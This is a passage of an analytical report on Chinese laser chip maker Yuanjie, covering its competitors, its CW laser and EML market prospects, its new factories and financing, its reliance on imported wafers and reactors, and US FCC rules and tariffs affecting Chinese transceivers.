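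Source Photonics, where Zhang Xingang worked before he founded Yuanjie, makes both transceivers and laser chips and now belongs to the Chinese electronics manufacturer Dongshan Precision. 锦缎研究院 reports that Source Photonics produces 100G EMLs in volume and has sent out samples of a 200G version. Lightwave's *Source Photonics* (2026) reports that the company's 1.6T transceivers instead use InP chips that combine several DFB lasers with Mach-Zehnder modulators at 200 Gb/s per lane. Like EMLs, these chips create and modulate light on one crystal, but they modulate it by interference rather than absorption. A company that can make these chips in quantity would need neither Yuanjie's CW lasers nor Lumentum's EMLs for its own transceivers.

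Shijia Photonics (仕佳光子) is closer to Yuanjie's CW business. 每日经济新闻's *源杰科技：120mW等目前正在开发、进展顺利* (2026) links to an August report that Shijia was shipping products for co-packaged optics in small batches. Shijia also makes passive optical parts, so the products in the report may not be lasers. If they are, Shijia reached small-batch sales while Yuanjie's 300 mW laser was still in validation. Accelink, a large transceiver maker in Wuhan, is more a potential customer than a direct competitor, though it makes some of its own laser chips.

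None of these four companies fits the description of any supplier in CIC's top ten for all laser chips, so each probably sold less than RMB 170 million of them to outside customers in 2025, compared with Yuanjie's RMB 600 million. But these figures leave out chips that companies make for their own use. 锦缎研究院 gives Source Photonics a little over 4% of the world market, which would put it ahead of Yuanjie if internal use counts. Yuanjie leads Chinese companies in sales of CW lasers to other firms, but it has no comparable lead in EMLs.

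### A small research budget

Yuanjie spent RMB 80.8 million (about US$11 million) on research and development in 2025, up from RMB 54.5 million in 2024 and RMB 30.9 million in 2023. Lumentum spends around US$300 million a year, about 27 times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since Lumentum also develops transceivers, optical switches and industrial lasers. But Yuanjie's research team, which had 106 people in 2025, has to work on faster EMLs, stronger CW lasers, new broadband chips and a move to larger wafers all at once.

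Money is less of a constraint than it was. Yuanjie's 2025 research budget was less than 10% of the cash its operations generated in the first nine months of 2026. Experienced laser engineers and time on production machines are harder to get quickly, and the machines are busy with CW orders.

### Whether CW lasers will stay the smaller market

Yuanjie's supporters reply that sceptics are judging the company by a market that is about to change. As transceiver makers adopt silicon photonics, they buy fewer EMLs and more CW lasers. CIC expects silicon photonics to take 63.7% of data-center optical revenue in 2030, up from 29.4% in 2024. It also forecasts that CW lasers will almost catch up with EMLs by then, counting the chips that transceiver makers produce for themselves.

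| Market size (US$ billion) | 2025 | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW lasers up to 100 mW | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| CW lasers above 100 mW | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| All CW lasers | 0.2 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| EMLs | 1.9 | 4.8 | 9.1 | 10.7 |

On these numbers, a company strong in CW lasers but absent from EMLs would compete for nearly half of a US$20.8 billion market. The forecast implies fiftyfold growth in CW sales in five years, so the 2030 total is very uncertain. The forecast shift toward CW lasers is easier to believe, because at 1.6T the silicon photonics design already needs half as many InP chips.

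But sceptics can draw a new argument from the same table. CIC expects the market for CW lasers up to 100 mW, the only CW lasers Yuanjie sells in volume, to stop growing around 2029, with most of the later growth coming from more powerful ones. Among EMLs, it expects chips of 200G and above to account for US$7.8 billion of the 2030 total. Together, the more powerful CW lasers and these faster EMLs make up US$14.4 billion, or 69% of the combined market, and Yuanjie doesn't yet sell either in volume.

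Demand for stronger lasers comes mainly from co-packaged optics and near-packaged optics, which sit a little further from the switch chip. A 300 mW laser shared by eight lanes gives each one 37.5 mW, about the same as a 70 mW laser shared by two. One 300 mW laser can therefore replace four 70 mW lasers, which saves space and assembly work. But it carries more current, produces more heat, and cuts off eight lanes rather than two if it fails. Yuanjie has two 300 mW designs, one of which adds an optical amplifier to the laser on the same chip.

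Brokers and analysts disagree about how far behind Chinese makers are. 东兴证券's *通信光互联行业：CW 激光器重构全球光芯片产业格局* (2026) finds no generation gap, because Chinese and foreign firms are developing lasers of 150, 300 and 400 mW at the same time. 锦缎研究院 puts Chinese firms one or two generations behind in both high-power CW lasers and advanced EMLs. Product schedules suggest a smaller gap than that. According to 东兴证券, Coherent had engineering samples of a 400 mW laser in 2025 and planned volume production for the third quarter of 2026. 每日经济新闻 reported that Yuanjie was still validating its 300 mW laser with customers in October 2026 and hoped to ship it in batches in 2027. If both kept to their plans, Yuanjie would reach the market at least a few months after Coherent, with a less powerful chip.

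Which suppliers the switch makers approve matters more than a few months' difference in timing. In 2025, NVIDIA named Lumentum, Coherent and Sumitomo Electric among the partners for its first co-packaged switches. Broadcom also sells such switches and makes its own lasers. Yuanjie could sell lasers for plug-in transceivers to Chinese companies it already knew, but some of the largest buyers for co-packaged optics are US firms that already have a supplier. Yuanjie has yet to announce a volume order from any of them.

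## New capacity, imported inputs and US rules

Yuanjie's supporters and sceptics disagree mainly about what will happen once CW lasers are no longer scarce. Yuanjie is spending heavily on the assumption that customers will still want its chips then. Whether that spending pays off also depends on its access to wafers and machines it can't make itself, and on whether US cloud companies can keep buying Chinese transceivers.

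### More than RMB 6.7 billion of new factories

Yuanjie raised its designed capacity by 77% in 2025, from 65.3 million standard units to 115.3 million, and used 90.1% of it. In 2024 it had used only 68.1%, partly because it was converting lines to make CW lasers.

In 2025 Yuanjie's revenue was about RMB 5.8 for each standard unit it produced. At that rate, its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would have required 278 million units, more than three times what the 2025 lines could make in nine months. Yuanjie may have added machines, improved its yields and sold chips from stock. But the jump in gross margin between 2025 and 2026 suggests that higher prices or more valuable chips also played a large part, and any price increases caused by the shortage may not last.

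Yuanjie announced three expansions in 2026.

| Announced | Site | Investment (RMB billion) | Construction time | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Xixian New Area, near Xi'an (second phase of an existing base) | 1.25 | 18 months | From end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| August | Xixian New Area (new plant) | 4.27 | 24 months | 2028 |
| November | Suzhou (rented factory) | Up to 1.2 | 12 months | Around end of 2027 |

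The February project is well advanced. In October 每日经济新闻 reported that the buildings and some of the cleanrooms were ready, and by December 1 the first machines had arrived for setting up, according to 东方财富网. The Suzhou factory should be quick to equip because Yuanjie is renting the building, and Innolight is also expanding in the city. The August plant accounts for nearly two-thirds of the money and is the least certain of the three. Yicai noted that Yuanjie didn't disclose which lasers it will make there or how many.

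Yuanjie can't yet pay for the three projects from its own business. They would take almost six years of operating cash flow at the rate of the first nine months of 2026. Selling shares is the obvious way to fill the gap. At the December 1 price of RMB 811, the company was worth about RMB 101 billion, so issuing new shares equal to 5% of the company would raise about RMB 5 billion. At the June peak of RMB 1,968, it could have raised the same sum by issuing about 2%.

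The Hong Kong listing could supply that money, but its status is unclear. Applications there normally lapse after six months unless renewed, so Yuanjie's March 2026 application would have needed renewing in September. A long delay would matter most for the August plant, because the other two projects together cost about RMB 2.5 billion.

### Lasting demand or a coming glut

Yuanjie's competitors are expanding on a similar schedule. In April 2026 Coherent was planning to double its capacity within two years, with a focus on silicon photonics and co-packaged optics, according to TrendForce's *Yuanjie’s Share Price Surpasses Kweichow Moutai’s* (2026). Much of Coherent's new output will therefore be the same kind of product as Yuanjie's. Lumentum was enlarging existing factories, which is faster than building new ones, and looking at acquisitions and new sites. In March, NVIDIA invested US$2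 billion (about RMB 13 billion) in each company to secure its supply of optical parts. Each investment is about twice the combined cost of Yuanjie's three projects.

东方财富网 reports that Yuanjie's Chinese competitors are also investing. Shijia Photonics plans to put RMB 1.46 billion into CW lasers and their mounts. Dongshan Precision has raised its budget for Source Photonics' laser chips and transceivers from US$1.2 billion to US$1.7 billion. Accelink has started a RMB 10.2 billion project for advanced optical components, including silicon photonics chips. Shijia's project will clearly compete with Yuanjie's lasers, but not all of the other spending will go into competing products.

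There is good evidence that demand will last for some time. Lumentum's chief executive said in April that within two quarters the company could have sold all its capacity through 2028. At least one major customer has already told Innolight what it expects to need in 2028. Cambridge Industries Group (剑桥科技), a Shanghai transceiver maker that fits the description of Yuanjie's second-largest customer in 2025, plans to add capacity for at least 10 million high-speed transceivers a year by the end of 2027. If all of these transceivers used silicon photonics, they would need 20 million to 40 million CW lasers a year, compared with the 17.7 million data-center chips of all kinds that Yuanjie sold in 2025.

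On a sceptical reading, many of these companies are building capacity for the same orders. In a shortage, buyers often order more than they need, or order from several suppliers at once, and cut back when deliveries improve. A shortage of other parts could also reduce demand for CW lasers, since a transceiver maker that can't get enough signal processors can't use all the lasers it has ordered. 东方财富网 reports that shortages of signal processors and EMLs are already holding back deliveries of 1.6T transceivers.

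Yuanjie has experienced a milder version of this in telecom lasers, where falling prices contributed to its 2024 loss even though it sold 78% more of them that year.

By a rough calculation, halving CW prices would cut Yuanjie's pre-tax profit by more than 60%, even if it sold twice as many chips. At the third-quarter rate, Yuanjie has annual sales of about RMB 2.7 billion, production costs of RMB 0.5 billion and overheads of RMB 0.3 billion, which leaves RMB 1.9 billion before tax. If the new factories let it sell twice as many chips at half the price, sales would stay the same but production costs would double to RMB 1.0 billion. Writing off the factories over ten years would add RMB 0.7 billion a year in depreciation, leaving a profit of around RMB 0.7 billion. If prices halved and volume didn't grow, Yuanjie would make a small loss.

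Oversupply looks unlikely before 2028. Coherent will take until then to double its capacity, and foreign makers have been giving EMLs priority over CW lasers. The August plant faces a greater risk because it should open only about a year before CIC expects the market for CW lasers up to 100 mW to stop growing. If that forecast is right, the plant will need to make 300 mW lasers or fast EMLs to earn a good return. Yuanjie has time to equip the plant for these chips, but customers have to approve them first.

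The prices in Yuanjie's 2027 contracts will be the best early indication of whether demand is keeping up with new capacity. If a 70 mW laser keeps its price while Yuanjie, Coherent and Shijia all add capacity, demand is probably as strong as Yuanjie's executives say. A falling price and utilization well below 90% would suggest a glut.

### Wafers and machines from outside

Yuanjie does its own epitaxy but still buys the blank InP wafers on which it grows the layers. Its claim that owning epitaxy machines frees it from outside suppliers of epitaxy and wafers is therefore true only of epitaxy. Sumitomo Electric, the US company AXT and Japan's JX Advanced Metals have long dominated the separate business of growing large InP crystals with few defects. Sumitomo is the leading wafer maker and, if it is the company CIC describes, also the largest seller of CW lasers.

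Two of Yuanjie's five largest suppliers in 2025 sold it wafers. One is a Beijing producer of semiconductor materials, which sold it RMB 13.5 million of wafers. The description fits Beijing Tongmei, the wafer-making subsidiary of AXT, a US company. If the supplier is Tongmei, one of Yuanjie's main sources of wafers is in China but US-owned. The other is a Shaanxi seller of electronic components, which supplied RMB 16.1 million of wafers and components. It doesn't make the wafers itself, so they could have been made in China or abroad.

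Together these purchases came to less than 5% of Yuanjie's 2025 revenue, so it could easily afford a higher wafer price. An interruption in supply would be much worse, because Yuanjie keeps enough materials for about two months of production, and a new wafer supplier has to pass quality tests before its wafers go into customers' lasers.

Chinese wafer production is growing. A subsidiary of Yunnan Germanium plans to spend RMB 189 million on a line that can make 450,000 four-inch-equivalent InP wafers a year, according to TrendForce. Quality is a bigger problem than volume, since defects in the wafer can spread into the layers above and shorten the life of a high-power laser. China also has some leverage over foreign laser makers because, since February 2025, it has required licences to export InP and trimethylindium, the gas source of indium in epitaxy. If export licences for wafers made in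 Beijing are delayed, Yuanjie can still buy the wafers while its foreign competitors wait.

Yuanjie's dependence on equipment is more serious. Its most important tools are epitaxy reactors, the electron-beam machines that draw the gratings, and chip testers. It doesn't name their makers, though it says it generally doesn't rely on a single supplier for important equipment. Germany's Aixtron is the leading maker of reactors for InP, and Veeco of the United States is an alternative. Laser makers mostly buy electron-beam machines from JEOL and Elionix of Japan or Raith of Germany.

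AMEC, a large Chinese maker of epitaxy reactors, built that business on reactors for gallium nitride LEDs. InP needs different gases, temperatures and controls, so experience with LEDs only partly carries over. Chinese electron-beam machines are even newer. Even a good Chinese tool would take time to adopt, because Yuanjie would have to adjust its recipes and ask customers to approve the resulting lasers again.

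Reactors that can grow InP are on the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of dual-use goods, which Germany, Japan and the United States all use for their export controls. Exporters may therefore need a government licence to ship one to China. A refusal would mainly delay new factories, especially the August plant, which has the longest wait for its machines. Yuanjie could keep running the reactors it already has, although parts and servicing could become harder to get.

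Yuanjie's lasers are domestic in the sense that a Chinese company designs the chips, grows the layers and processes the wafers in Shaanxi, but not everything that goes into them is Chinese. A transceiver maker that switches from Lumentum to Yuanjie no longer needs an imported laser, but it still depends indirectly on imported equipment. The clearest sign of change would be a Yuanjie laser made on Chinese reactors and electron-beam machines that had passed customer validation.

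### The reported ban on Chinese transceivers

Yuanjie sells little outside mainland China, but many of its lasers leave the country inside transceivers. Chinese companies shipped about two-thirds of the world's optical transceivers in 2025 and earned about 60% of worldwide revenue from transceivers for data communication, according to Counterpoint Research figures in *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026). US cloud companies are among the biggest buyers.

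The main threat to those sales comes from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that must authorize nearly all electronic equipment that emits radio-frequency energy, even unintentionally. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and new models on the list can't get authorization. The list originally covered equipment from specific companies such as Huawei. Since December 2025 the FCC has added whole categories of foreign-made products, including drones and consumer routers.

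On August 4, 2026, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a ban on imports of new Chinese transceiver models to prevent data theft and malware. Innolight's shares fell by as much as 16% the next day (Stanciuc, *The US wants Chinese optics out of its AI data centres*, 2026). Innolight replied that the FCC had issued no such document, and its competitor Eoptolink said it couldn't verify the report (TechNode, *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports*, 2026).

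The industry was relieved in mid-September when the FCC's final rule did not mention transceivers. But the rule appears to be an order on components that the FCC adopted on July 22, almost two weeks before the Reuters report, and published in September. If so, the omission is little evidence that the FCC has dropped the transceiver ban.

By late October the FCC still hadn't added transceivers to its Covered List. *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley dated October 27, lists the categories of foreign-made products as drones, consumer routers, power inverters and advanced robots.

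Counterpoint argued that a ban would make companies such as Amazon and Microsoft pay more for transceivers and get less use out of their AI processors. The FCC might limit the damage by making exceptions, as it did for routers. It exempted some foreign-made models and let companies change the hardware in others when parts ran short. However, applicants for an exemption must commit to moving production to the United States.

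Even a strict ban would not take full effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026), models already authorized can stay on sale, but any new model or variant needs new authorization. Chinese companies could therefore keep selling their current 800G and 1.6T transceivers but might lose the US market for the next generation. The categories also apply to all foreign production, so moving assembly from China to Thailand wouldn't avoid a ban written the same way.

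Customer F, probably Innolight, provided 53.4% of Yuanjie's revenue in 2025. If three-quarters of the lasers it bought went into transceivers for US companies, about 40% of Yuanjie's revenue depended on US buyers through this one customer. The actual share of those lasers that went into transceivers for US companies isn't public. A ban would also send orders to non-Chinese transceiver makers, which are more likely to buy lasers from Lumentum, Broadcom or Sumitomo, or to make their own, as Coherent does.

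### Whether US rules reach the laser itself

The July order does cover parts inside a device. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) bars authorization of a device containing a "logic-bearing" component from a company on the Covered List if the FCC would have rejected the whole device had that company made it. The rule took effect on October 13, and the FCC soon used it to keep two products with chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon off the US market.

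Yuanjie's lasers probably fall outside this rule. The definition covers parts that generate and use more than 9,000 timing pulses a second and work digitally, or that use radio-frequency energy to process data (Wiley, *FCC Expands Covered List Prohibitions to Devices with Certain Logic-Bearing Hardware Components*, 2026). A CW laser emits steady light and does neither. An EML is less clear-cut because it switches at high speed, but it only follows a signal from another chip. The transceiver's signal processor clearly meets the definition.

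The rule also applies only to companies on the list and their affiliates. Huawei invested in Yuanjie in 2020, but it held less than 5% when Yuanjie went public, and the FCC treats a company as an affiliate at roughly 10% ownership. Yuanjie itself would have to be added to the list before the rule could apply to its chips.

Two changes could bring Yuanjie's lasers under the FCC's restrictions. First, the FCC has proposed banning every component from a listed company, with or without logic. This would affect Yuanjie only if it were on the list. The FCC has also proposed requiring applicants to submit a list of a device's hardware parts. Replies to comments on these proposals were due September 21, according to Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules*. Second, the FCC could create a category for foreign-made transceivers that also names their critical components, as its category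 for drones does. A US transceiver maker might then have to avoid Yuanjie's lasers even though Yuanjie isn't on the list.

### Tariffs and the unfinished US plant

Tariffs affect Yuanjie less directly. The United States raised its tariff on Chinese semiconductors to 50% in January 2025, which would add about RMB 11 to a RMB 22 laser. Yuanjie pays almost none of this because it sells its chips to factories in China. The finished transceiver crosses the US border, and its tariff normally depends on where the manufacturer assembled it. Higher tariffs on Chinese transceivers therefore give Innolight a reason to assemble more of them outside China, but not to change its laser supplier.

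The chip tariff matters more if Yuanjie tries to sell to transceiver or switch makers in the United States. A US factory would avoid the tariff and could also help Yuanjie if the FCC restricted foreign-made lasers. Yuanjie has a US production site, but construction was at an early stage when the company applied for its Hong Kong listing, and all three expansions it announced in 2026 are in China.

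Yuanjie's US plant could help the company if future US rules focus on where a laser is made, but not if they focus on who makes it. The FCC has proposed treating a product as "produced by" any company that controls a major stage of its creation, including design. Under that definition, a laser from the US plant would still count as Yuanjie's. A volume order from a US customer would be the best evidence that buyers expect Yuanjie to remain an acceptable supplier.
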